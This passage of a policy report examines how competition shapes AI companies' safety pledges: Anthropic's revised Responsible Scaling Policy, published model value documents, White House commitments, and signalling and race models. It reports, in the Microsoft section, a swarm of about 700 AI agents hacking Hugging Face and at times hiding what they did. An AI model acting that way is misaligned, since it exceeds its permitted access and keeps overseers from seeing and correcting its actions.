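The second option has become much cheaper since 2022. Unitree launched its Go2 at $1,600 the year after the letter, while Boston Dynamics' Spot has sold for about $75,000, and Unitree sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025. Boston Dynamics says it talks to each buyer, which is feasible for a company that sells a few expensive machines directly. A company that sells thousands through dealers and online shops would have to spend much of its profit checking who they were for. In 2026 Boston Dynamics warned Congress that low Chinese prices would drive American companies out of the market. If that happens,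 Boston Dynamics, the signatory with the clearest contractual ban on weapons, will have lost its customers to competitors that check less carefully.

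## Safety policies and value documents revised under commercial competition

Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise in February 2026, in the same week that it refused to give up its military red lines. Since 2023 it had said that it would stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It now argued that stopping while its competitors carried on could make the world less safe. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have published documents describing the values they want their models to have, but these place far more demands on the models than on the companies. A study of 16 companies' commitments to the White House found that outsiders often can't check whether companies keep promises about their own conduct.

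### Anthropic's promise of 2023

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a blunter sentence from the original, requiring Anthropic "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if those models outpaced its safety procedures.

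The policy used if-then rules. If a model became capable enough to help somebody make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level. It defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely blank, because it found safeguards hard to specify for models several generations away.

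In a post about the 2026 revision, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped that its own staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, that competitors would adopt similar policies, and that governments would act as the dangers became clear. The company says it knew it might be unable to meet some of the later requirements alone. It did not make its promise depend on anyone's help, but it did include exceptions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless actor. From October 2024, the company could also lower its required safeguards if another leading developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the earlier policy as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", which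 overlooks these exceptions.

Some of these hopes came true. Within months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and California and New York later began to require developers to publish them. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards, including classifiers that block material on chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic had also been adjusting the rules, according to its change log. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. In May 2025 it decided that level 3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, such as an employee skilled enough to steal a model.

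Anthropic defended the last change by arguing that the danger at level 3 came mainly from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a few disloyal employees would add little to it. But it made the change in the same month it first had to meet the standard. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

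### What the 2026 revision changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that the company had set at least one of the new policy's goals by 19 February, so the ultimatum did not prompt the rewrite.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two differ most for models that could automate AI research. For these models, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that nobody, including the most capable states, could use or steal them to cause a catastrophe. Its own plans are to run ambitious security projects, keep central records of its AI development,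 test its safeguards and publish what it finds. It adds that it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

Two kinds of publication now serve much of the old rule's purpose. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic calls "not hard commitments", and the company grades its own progress towards them. Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. The chief executive and one other officer decide whether the reasoning is good enough. If the reasoning depends heavily on the claim that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve it. An outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information.

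Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both limited to models that can automate AI research. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

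Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor. Suppose Anthropic and a company with weak safeguards were both about to automate AI research. Anthropic would not be clearly ahead, and its competitors would not all be careful, so neither promise would require it to pause. The old policy might also have let Anthropic continue, because it made an exception when competitors lacked equivalent protections, but Anthropic would have had to lower its own requirements first. In April, Anthropic added that it might pause even where neither promise applied, and under the current text it would "strongly consider" doing so.

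Later revisions tightened some commitments and loosened others. In April the company gave the Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it stopped requiring that all staff with ordinary clearance see the complete Risk Reports, and instead required that at least 200 employees see them. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on 2 December, along with marked-up copies showing what changed in each revision.

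### The argument about competitors

Anthropic says it faces a "collective action problem", because the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If one pauses while the others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

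The argument is good against a long pause that nobody else joins. It also assumes that Anthropic's presence at the front of the field makes AI safer, a central belief of the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who ...". Someone who doubts that Anthropic makes much better choices than its competitors has less reason to worry about it falling behind.

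The argument also gives little weight to what a pause might achieve. Anthropic says its 2023 policy led competitors to adopt similar ones and helped shape legislation. A company that stopped work at great expense might influence others more than a published policy did, or it might simply lose its customers. Nobody knows which, because Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it was tested at the higher levels.

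Anthropic gave other reasons in its February post. Its test results were ambiguous. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also had unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The post also said that federal action had been slow and that RAND had described the strictest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

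The point about ambiguous tests has nothing to do with competitors and is a fair criticism of any rule with a fixed threshold, but Anthropic had found a way to handle it by applying the stricter safeguards whenever it was unsure. The point about security depends on competition. Under the old policy, a company that could not secure a dangerous model would not normally build it, and that result is unacceptable only if somebody else is going to build one.

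### Did the promise bend, or did Anthropic correct it?

One reading of the revision is that Anthropic kept its promise only until doing so was about to become difficult. The company's own account fits this reading quite well, since it reports meeting level 3 "at reasonable costs" and doubts that it could do the same for the higher levels. Competition was also foreseeable in 2023, and a promise made in advance is supposed to hold despite it.

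Some people relied on Anthropic's safety policy as a binding promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one participant concedes that it was easy to think Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast", meaning that it was committing in advance so that it could not give in to temptation later. A critic replies that Anthropic employees told him exactly this more than a dozen times. He adds that, if he remembers correctly, they did not describe the policy as depending on other companies.

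The other reading is that Anthropic honestly corrected a promise that only made sense if others joined in. It explained the change publicly, when it could have kept the wording and defined levels 4 and 5 so loosely that it would always comply. Anthropic says it rejected that option because loose definitions would have undermined the spirit of the policy. A company that only wanted to escape its promise without embarrassment would probably have chosen them.

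Both readings are partly right. Anthropic was open about the change, and its worries about ambiguous tests and unattainable security were real. But the old policy already allowed exceptions if competitors acted recklessly, so Anthropic could have kept the general promise and used an exception if needed. Instead, it withdrew the promise before the situation it feared had arisen. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause, so outsiders could reasonably treat it as one, even with its exceptions.

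Even after the revision, Anthropic held back its newest model. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced a six-week delay to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. He may extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This is evidence for the more charitable reading, because a company that had given up on restraint would have released the model.

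The evidence is limited, however. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused general release, but the 2023 promise also covered training. The delay may not have harmed the company much either. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news and that the company was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies. Anthropic therefore had something to gain from showing caution.

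The softer goals have had some effect too. Anthropic aimed to develop, by January 2027, an internal method for finding weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons safeguards that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find them. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, but reported that it finished in October. Anthropic set this goal and judged the result itself, but the risk of publicly missing the deadline probably put some pressure on its staff. It has also promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). This is a sensible next step, since Anthropic says it cannot slow down alone.

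### Three documents about how models should behave

The Responsible Scaling Policy governs what Anthropic does, while the company's constitution for Claude mainly governs how the model behaves. OpenAI's Model Spec and Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct also mainly govern model behavior. A model that lies to a user may violate the document written for it without its maker having broken any promise.

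Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses the text in training. The company aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with the constitution. It also promises to be open about the ways Claude falls short, for example in the system cards it publishes about its models, so a fault in Claude would break that promise only if Anthropic concealed it.

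OpenAI has published a Model Spec since 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* gives an example of the kind of conflict the document has to address. A security firm may want a model to write fake phishing emails to train software that protects its customers, but a scammer could use the same emails. The Model Spec contains both general values and explicit rules, and there is a process for changing individual parts. *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the document a "north star" for OpenAI's own work and commits the company to investing in ways for the public to comment. The company is mainly promising to be open about its intentions and to keep revising them.

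Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models on 14 September 2026 and asked for comments over six weeks. The code would require the models to communicate in ways people can understand and never to resist correction or shutdown. A model would also have to treat any breach of the code as a failure, even if it completed its task. *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Reuters the company would then use the code to train its models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) gives the code's length as 37 pages and the starting date as 2027.

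Microsoft's AI code of conduct covers only the models Microsoft makes. It does not bind the models Microsoft hosts for other companies, as Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*. A business that uses another developer's model through Microsoft's cloud therefore can't rely on the code, even though it is Microsoft's customer.

The companies also write for different readers. Anthropic names Claude as the primary audience of its constitution. OpenAI wants the Model Spec to give the public "something concrete to examine, question, and improve", and also uses it to guide staff. Microsoft's draft is for the people it is consulting, including its customers, and the finished version will also be for its models.

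Developers disagree most clearly about what their models are. Anthropic says it is "deeply uncertain" whether Claude could have sentience or moral status. Microsoft says its AI is "not conscious", rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights, and writes in its draft that "People matter more than AI". Microsoft very likely had Anthropic in mind when it wrote that passage, and customers alarmed by talk of model welfare can now choose a supplier that rejects the idea. OpenAI stands out more for how much it invites the public to question its rules than for what it believes about its models.

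Microsoft had commercial reasons to want its own identity, because it had depended heavily on OpenAI's technology before the two companies drifted apart. Gizmodo's *Microsoft is exploiting legal fears to sell its powerful new AI model* treats "humanist superintelligence" as a slogan Microsoft uses to position itself. TechRadar's *We need an AI that places humanity first* describes Suleyman explaining the idea while launching seven new models. But he had already argued in Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* for AI "within limits" rather than systems with a high degree of autonomy, so he did not invent the position for the code.

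Suleyman also pointed to an incident in July, when a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to hide what they had done. He called it a "warning shot" and urged the laboratories to coordinate. A competitor's failure makes Microsoft's stricter rules more attractive, but it is also a good reason to write them.

Anthropic's approach has admirers with no commercial interest in promoting it. In *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, thezvi, a harsh critic of the company's revised safety policy, judged the constitution "by far the best approach being tried today". Outsiders can also test a public model against the document its developer has published, and *SpecEval* (2025) addresses this kind of measurement. A company's promises about itself are harder to test because most of the evidence is inside the company.

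### Did companies keep their commitments to the White House?

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased model weights and helping people recognise AI-generated content. The White House did not set a penalty for breaking the commitments or a procedure for checking whether companies kept them.

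Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They used the original wording to divide the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company takes steps to protect children. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers did not count leaks, press reports or outside analyses.

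The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers, all with at least 60%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, averaging 17% across three indicators. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and Palantir.

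A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence; the company may still have acted. The companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments, and a sensible company might well keep quiet about how it guards its weights. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they have little to guard. The 17% is therefore good evidence that the public could not tell how well the weights were protected, but only weak evidence that the protection was poor.

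Some companies' scores may also be too high. A large developer has more staff to write reports, and it earned the same point for a practice whether it adopted the practice because of its promise or would have followed it anyway. Wang and colleagues could not tell which was the case. They recommended that, six months after making such commitments, companies publish an account of what they have done and explain what they changed.

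Anthropic at least had to publish a new policy to withdraw its promise to pause, so critics could compare the two versions. The White House commitments were so vague, and compliance with them was checked so little, that a company could stop keeping one without revising anything.

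## How competition could lead a company to state its values: signalling and race models

A company can win customers and recruits by publishing its values, whether or not it holds them. Outsiders therefore need a reason to believe the company, and economists usually look at how much it would lose by making a promise it did not mean. Competition can lead a company to make a promise it intends to keep, make an empty one, or stay silent about limits it really has. Which of these it does depends mainly on how much it gains by speaking and whether it would lose more by breaking its promise or by keeping it.

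### Costly signals

A costly signal is a statement or act that people believe because someone who did not mean it would lose too much by making it. The economist Michael Spence gave the standard example in 1973. Employers cannot see how able a job applicant is. Suppose that a degree teaches nothing useful but that able people find it easier to earn one. If the higher salary is worth the effort only to able people, only they will get degrees, and employers can infer ability from the degree. Employers would learn nothing if everyone found the degree equally hard, however hard it was, because able and less able people would then make the same choice.

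A company's values are hidden in much the same way. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) argues that explicit statements of ethical commitment cannot signal ethical intent on their own. They work only if companies that make them reliably behave better than companies that do not. Any company can publish a list of principles, so Rosenstock asks how easily a company could send each signal without doing what it implies.

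Costs differ in when the sender pays them and in whether they depend on what the sender does later. By combining these two distinctions, Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, arrived at four kinds of signal. Quek was writing about countries that threaten war, but companies could use all four:

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does it depend on later conduct? | What a company might do |
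|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | Make a public pledge that it would be embarrassed to break |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Build an expensive testing laboratory |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Agree to pay for outside audits every year |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender recovers the money if it keeps its word | Leave a deposit that it forfeits if it breaks the pledge |

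CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds of costly signal to AI in 2023, including to companies that release language models. It defined costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender loses something if it backs down. This definition fits tying hands well, but not sunk or instalment costs, which the sender bears even if it keeps its promise. The difference matters because only a cost that depends on what a company does later gives it a reason to keep its word.

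Quek also tested how people react to the four kinds, in experiments with 1,707 American adults. Participants read that one country had threatened another with war over some territory, and that the signal had a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They rated, from 0 to 6, how likely the country was to carry out its threat. When the country had tied its hands, the average rating was 4.45 with no cost, 4.18 with a low cost and 4.91 with a high one. Sunk and instalment costs produced a similar pattern, in which a low cost was no more convincing than none. Ratings rose at each step only for reducible costs, from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95.

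If people judge companies in the same way, a pledge with a token penalty is hardly better than a pledge with no penalty. The experiments are only weak evidence for this, since participants judged threats between imaginary countries, not a company's promise to give up revenue. But the pattern makes sense, because a company that picks a small penalty when it could have picked a large one may be expecting to pay it.

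### What carries over from states to companies

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the four kinds to the harder problem of how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them as independent states. In their model, a country that is either restrained or aggressive sends a signal. Its rival then decides whether to attack before the country becomes overwhelmingly powerful. If the rival waits, the country gains that power and decides whether to use it.

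Sunk and instalment costs do not help a country signal restraint in this model. An aggressive country has even more to gain from avoiding an early war than a restrained one, because it can dominate its rival afterwards, so it will pay any amount that a restrained country would. Once it has paid, it has no reason to hold back, because the money is gone whatever it does next.

Tying hands and reducible costs can work if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from aggression. Even an aggressive country then prefers to keep its word, so both kinds of country send the signal. The rival still cannot tell which kind it faces, but it can expect either kind to keep its word.

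Suppose a company promises to refuse some military work and spends $20 million on an ethics board to show that it is serious. An insincere company would gain just as much from the public's trust and could take the military's money later, so it would be at least as willing to spend the $20 million. The board is evidence of sincerity only if its net cost is lower for a sincere company, perhaps because that company wanted the board's advice anyway. A penalty for breaking the promise is a better signal because a company that keeps its word never pays it.

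Companies can bind themselves more easily than the country in Patell and Guest's model. An overwhelmingly powerful country might stop caring about its reputation, but a company still needs customers and staff, and a court can enforce its contracts. The deposit is also more practical for a company. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep valuable computer chips in a foreign jurisdiction that could seize them, but they admit this is far outside normal policy. A company could leave money with an independent trustee, though Google did nothing like this in 2018.

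Patell and Guest also describe two difficulties that companies share. One is what they call the power shift problem, where a penalty that looks large today may be small compared with what the sender could gain later. Google may have faced this problem as the market for military AI grew.

The type shift problem is that the sender may change its mind or get new leaders. In the model, the rival should hold off only if the chance of such a change is no greater than the harm of war divided by the harm of being dominated. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, the rival can accept at most a 10% chance. An engineer who joins a company because of its pledge faces a similar choice. The more she would hate working on weapons, the less risk of a reversal she can accept.

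A sender can also try to make the forbidden act impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. A company's technical restrictions are a modest version of this. Outsiders don't have to trust the company's motives, but they do have to check that the restrictions work and are still in place. Patell and Guest point out that developers still cannot reliably make AI systems refuse requests.

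### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers, in millions of dollars, to illustrate a pledge to refuse a particular military use. A sincere company would refuse that use with or without a pledge, while an insincere company would accept it if that paid better. Outsiders cannot tell the two apart.

- **b** is the benefit of making the pledge, from customers, recruits and investors who approve of it.
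- **q** is the probability that the military later demands the use.
- **m** is what the company would earn by accepting the demand.
- **r** is the cost of breaking the pledge, such as lost customers and resignations.
- **s** is the extra punishment for refusing in public, beyond anything the company would suffer for refusing quietly.

A sincere company that makes no pledge refuses quietly when the demand comes, and neither gains nor loses. If it makes the pledge, it gains b but expects to lose q·s, because its refusal will be public. It therefore makes the pledge if b > q·s.

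An insincere company that makes no pledge accepts any demand that comes, and so expects to earn q·m. If it has made the pledge, it must choose when the demand comes. It can break its word and end up with m − r, or keep its word and lose s. It will pick whichever is better, so it expects b + q·max(m − r, −s) from pledging. It prefers to stay silent if

q·m > b + q·max(m − r, −s),

which simplifies to

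b < q·min(r, m + s).

The expression min(r, m + s) is the least that the pledge can cost an insincere company once the demand arrives. Either the company pays for breaking its word, or it gives up the contract and suffers the punishment as well. Combining the two conditions, only sincere companies make the pledge when

**q·s < b < q·min(r, m + s).**

Now let q = 0.1, m = 200 and b = 10, and vary the two costs:

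| Cost of breaking the pledge (r) | Punishment for public refusal (s) | Lower limit, q·s | Upper limit, q·min(r, m + s) | Who pledges when b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50 | 5 | 25 | Sincere companies only |
| 400 | 150 | 15 | 35 | Nobody |
| 50 | 50 | 5 | 5 | Both kinds |

With r = 400 and s = 50, a sincere company expects to gain 10 − 5 = 5 from the pledge. An insincere company also expects 5 if it pledges, because breaking its word would be so expensive that it would have to refuse the contract. But it expects 20 if it stays silent, so it doesn't pledge. Anyone who sees the pledge can therefore conclude that the company is sincere.

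When the punishment rises to 150, a sincere company expects to lose 5 by pledging, so it stays silent too. Outsiders can no longer tell a company with firm limits from one with none.

If an insincere company would lose only 50 by breaking the pledge, it makes the pledge and plans to break it, because it expects 10 + 0.1 × (200 − 50) = 25, compared with 20 from silence. Changing the benefit would not solve this, because the lower and upper limits on it are equal. In general, the pledge can separate the two kinds of company only if r is greater than s, that is, if a company loses more by breaking its word than by keeping it.

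Outsiders may also care more about what a company does than about its motives. If the benefit rises to 30 in the earlier case with r = 400 and s = 50, an insincere company makes the pledge too, because it expects 30 − 5 = 25. But it would still rather refuse the contract than break its word. Outsiders therefore learn nothing about the company's sincerity but can rely on its promise, much as in Patell and Guest's result on tying hands.

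### Punishment and the incentive to speak

The letter s stands only for the extra punishment a company suffers because its refusal is public. On Judge Lin's view of Anthropic's punishment, s was large, while on the D.C. Circuit's view it was close to zero. When s is close to zero, a company that will refuse anyway has no reason to keep quiet. But if officials punish the refusal itself, a company has more to lose by refusing, and one that is only moderately attached to its limits might give them up.

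The timing of the punishment also matters. In the example, a company risks punishment only if the military makes the demand. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes President Trump's June directive as aimed at AI companies that limit government use. If officials ended a contract over a published limit, without waiting for a refusal, the punishment would be certain. A sincere company would then make the pledge only if b > s. With a benefit of 10 and a punishment of 50, it would stay silent, although it would make the pledge if the risk of that punishment were one in ten.

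Punishment can also make the remaining pledges more convincing. Suppose again that b = 30 and r = 400. Both kinds of company pledge if the punishment is 50. If it is 150, a sincere company still expects to gain 15 from pledging, but an insincere one does better by staying silent, so the government filters out insincere companies without intending to.

As the punishment rises further, a sincere company needs a larger benefit to justify making the pledge. Once s reaches 400, an insincere company that made the pledge would lose no more by breaking it than by keeping it, so the pledge can no longer separate sincere companies from insincere ones.

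### How rivals change the calculation

Rivals affect the numbers in the example in several ways. If some customers care about a company's values and no rival has made a similar pledge, b is high because the company can win those customers by making one. This is the simplest way competition produces public commitments. If every rival then copies the pledge, customers have no reason to switch, and b falls.

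Competition can weaken a pledge by reducing the loss a company suffers for breaking it. Customers who are angry about a broken promise can do little if every other supplier has broken the same one. Competition can also increase the penalty for keeping a pledge, because a government can punish one supplier and still buy from its rivals. Companies competing for military contracts may therefore discourage each other from setting public limits, without intending to.

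Ethical statements could spread even if no executive calculated their benefits. Rosenstock draws on evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that do well become more common. If companies with ethical statements attract more staff and investment, they will grow and others will imitate them, whatever the founders intended.

Rosenstock starts with a simple game in which one player sees how a coin has landed and sends one of two messages, and the other player guesses heads or tails. If both players gain from a correct guess, they eventually settle on a shared code, either by reasoning or by trial and error. But companies and the public do not always share an interest. An insincere company gains when the public misunderstands it, so it has a reason to copy what sincere companies say.

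A company may be unable to send the most convincing signals and still survive in the market, as Rosenstock warns. Different audiences can also draw different conclusions from the same statement, as Judge Katsas's use of Amodei's description of Claude showed. Rosenstock offers a way of thinking about signals but no solved model, and so does not predict which signals will last.

### When careful companies fall behind

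Race models are mathematical models of developers who gain by being first and may loosen safety or ethical limits to get there. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then working at OpenAI, describe the basic problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They also assume, as a worst case, that companies want only profit, though they do not believe this about real companies.

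Careful development takes time and money. If one company cuts back on it to move faster, its rivals fall behind and have a reason to cut back too. The companies may all end up in roughly the same competitive positions as before, but with more dangerous products.

Askell and colleagues represent this as a game between two companies, each of which is either careful or careless. They use letters for the payoffs, but as an illustration, suppose each company gets 3 if both are careful and 1 if both are careless. If only one is careless, it gets 4 and the careful one gets 0. Each company then does better by being careless, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both were careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known case of the more general game that the paper analyses. A public promise to be careful doesn't solve the problem, because even a rival that believes the promise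 does best by being careless.

Now suppose that lawsuits or unhappy customers reduce the payoff for taking advantage of a careful rival from 4 to 2. If a company believes that its rival will be careful with probability p, it expects 3p from being careful and 2p + (1 − p) = p + 1 from being careless. It should be careful if p is more than one half. A company's promise to be careful can now change its rival's behaviour, if it convinces the rival that the company is more likely than not to keep it.

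Competition can also produce public commitments in this way, because each company speaks to persuade the others. Askell and colleagues give a real example from 2018, when OpenAI was worried about a race and promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did.

"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" identifies five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate. They trust each other more, gain more when everyone is careful, and lose more when everyone is careless. They also lose less if they are careful and a rival is not, and gain less by being careless while a rival is careful. A close race makes several of these conditions harder to meet. Repeated dealings help because companies can build trust and retaliate against a rival that cheats. According to the paper, other industries,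 such as pharmaceuticals, avoid a race to the bottom mainly because regulation, lawsuits and customers make carelessness expensive.

This model fits refusals of military work less well than it fits safety. A company that sells an unsafe product may itself suffer from the accidents. But if every AI company accepts military contracts, they all get paid, and the harm falls mostly on other people. Companies that cared only about profit might prefer that outcome to everyone refusing, and would then have no reason to coordinate. The coordination problem arises only among companies that would rather nobody built a weapon but fear that a rival will build it anyway.

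### Promises with penalties

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues examine what happens if companies can attach penalties to their promises. In their model, two companies race for a large prize. Each either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them. If the companies finish together, they share the prize. A company that wins by skipping precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned.

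The risk of disaster determines whether the companies' individual and common interests conflict. Suppose an unsafe company moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. Two unsafe companies then earn about 1.5 times as much per period as two safe ones, provided they avoid a disaster. They do better on average if their chance of avoiding it is greater than 1/1.5, or a risk below about 33%. Above a risk of about 78%, safe behaviour spreads without any help. Between those figures, the companies would earn more if all of them were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads because it wins races.

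Han and colleagues then let the companies promise to be safe before the race begins. The promise takes effect only if both agree. If one breaks it, the other company or an outside institution can slow the offender down. A company that refuses to promise faces no penalty. The researchers calculate which strategies prevail in a population of 100 companies that tend to copy their more successful competitors.

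When the risk is low, most companies openly decline to promise precautions and don't take them. When it is high, most take precautions without promising to. Promises matter most in the lower part of the range of risk levels where the companies' interests conflict. There, the most successful companies make the promise, keep it and punish companies that break it. But if punishing a company slows the punisher just as much, some companies make the promise and break it.

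The successful punishers take precautions only when the other company has promised to do the same. Their success gives companies a respectable reason to make a commitment depend on what competitors do, as Anthropic partly does in its revised safety policy. Their example also shows how competition can weaken a commitment, because a company that applied this strategy to weapons would refuse to build them only as long as its rivals refused.

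Han and colleagues present voluntary commitments as a way to get safety where it is needed without penalising useful risk-taking elsewhere. That conclusion depends on their assumption that a disaster wipes out the risk-taker's earnings but harms nobody outside the race. If they counted harm to bystanders, companies would have to be safe at much lower levels of risk.

The penalties are also hard to reproduce in practice, because a company has no obvious lawful way to slow down a rival that breaks its word. The paper suggests damaging the rival's reputation or using legal contracts. Either would improve on the joint pledges by robot makers and researchers, which had no penalties.

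### Statements that help rivals

Rivals can give a company a reason to stay silent even if no government threatens it. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, considers a laboratory that finds proof that its AI is dangerous. Publishing a warning lets defenders prepare, but a rival may guess from it that the laboratory is well advanced, and speed up its own research.

Ding opens with Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased Mythos model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding cautions that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

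The model assumes that dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, and that an advanced laboratory loses more when a rival speeds up, because it has a lead to protect. Advanced laboratories therefore withhold warnings more often. In Ding's numerical example, about 18% of advanced laboratories with proof of danger publish it, compared with 28% of less advanced ones.

The rival speeds up after about 61% of warnings. If it always did so, many more of the advanced laboratories would stay silent. Most warnings would then come from laboratories not worth chasing, so the rival would no longer gain by speeding up.

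Rewarding laboratories for warnings has mixed effects. When Ding raises the reward in the example, 33% of advanced laboratories and 50% of the others publish their findings, but the rival now speeds up every time. The warnings then increase the risk of an accident, which they had slightly reduced at the original reward. Letting laboratories also report confidentially to defenders works better. At the original reward, this cuts the rival's response to a public warning from 61% to about 8% and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large.

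A value commitment differs from these warnings because a company cannot prove today what it will refuse next year, while a laboratory can prove that a danger exists. Rivals can still learn from a red line which contracts the company is willing to lose. By extension from Ding's argument, a company with a large military contract has more to lose by publishing its limits than a company with none.

Such a company might prefer to negotiate its limits privately, as some of the Pentagon's other suppliers may have done, because a private contract term does not alert rivals to an opening. But the company loses the benefit of pledging publicly, and if it later abandons the limit, its customers and staff may never find out. In the terms of the worked example, secrecy reduces b and r as well as s.

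### What the models leave out

In the models by Askell and colleagues and by Han and colleagues, governments and other institutions penalise carelessness or broken promises. The Pentagon, which was both a customer and an authority, instead punished Anthropic for keeping a limit. If an institution in Han and colleagues' model slowed the companies that kept their promises, unsafe behaviour would presumably spread faster than with no institution.

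The models also treat each company as a single decision-maker. At Google, the engineers who wanted a weapons pledge and the executives who later withdrew it had different interests. When staff can resign over a broken promise, r depends partly on how many would leave, a number even the executives may not know in advance.

Real companies can be more sincere about some values than others. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military use but kept the last two, so it evidently valued those more. A company's values can also change because of what it has said. If a pledge attracts employees who believe in it, the company may become more committed than it was when it made the pledge, and breaking it will become harder.

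Nobody can observe most of the numbers in these models, and companies can misjudge them. A company may sincerely intend to keep a promise because it has underestimated the value of a future contract, or may keep one it never believed in because it has overestimated the public's anger. An outsider who sees only that a company kept its pledge cannot tell whether it believed in the pledge or was acting out of self-interest without some idea of what it stood to gain or lose.

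## Which explanation fits: scaling costs, state power, staff, customers or conviction

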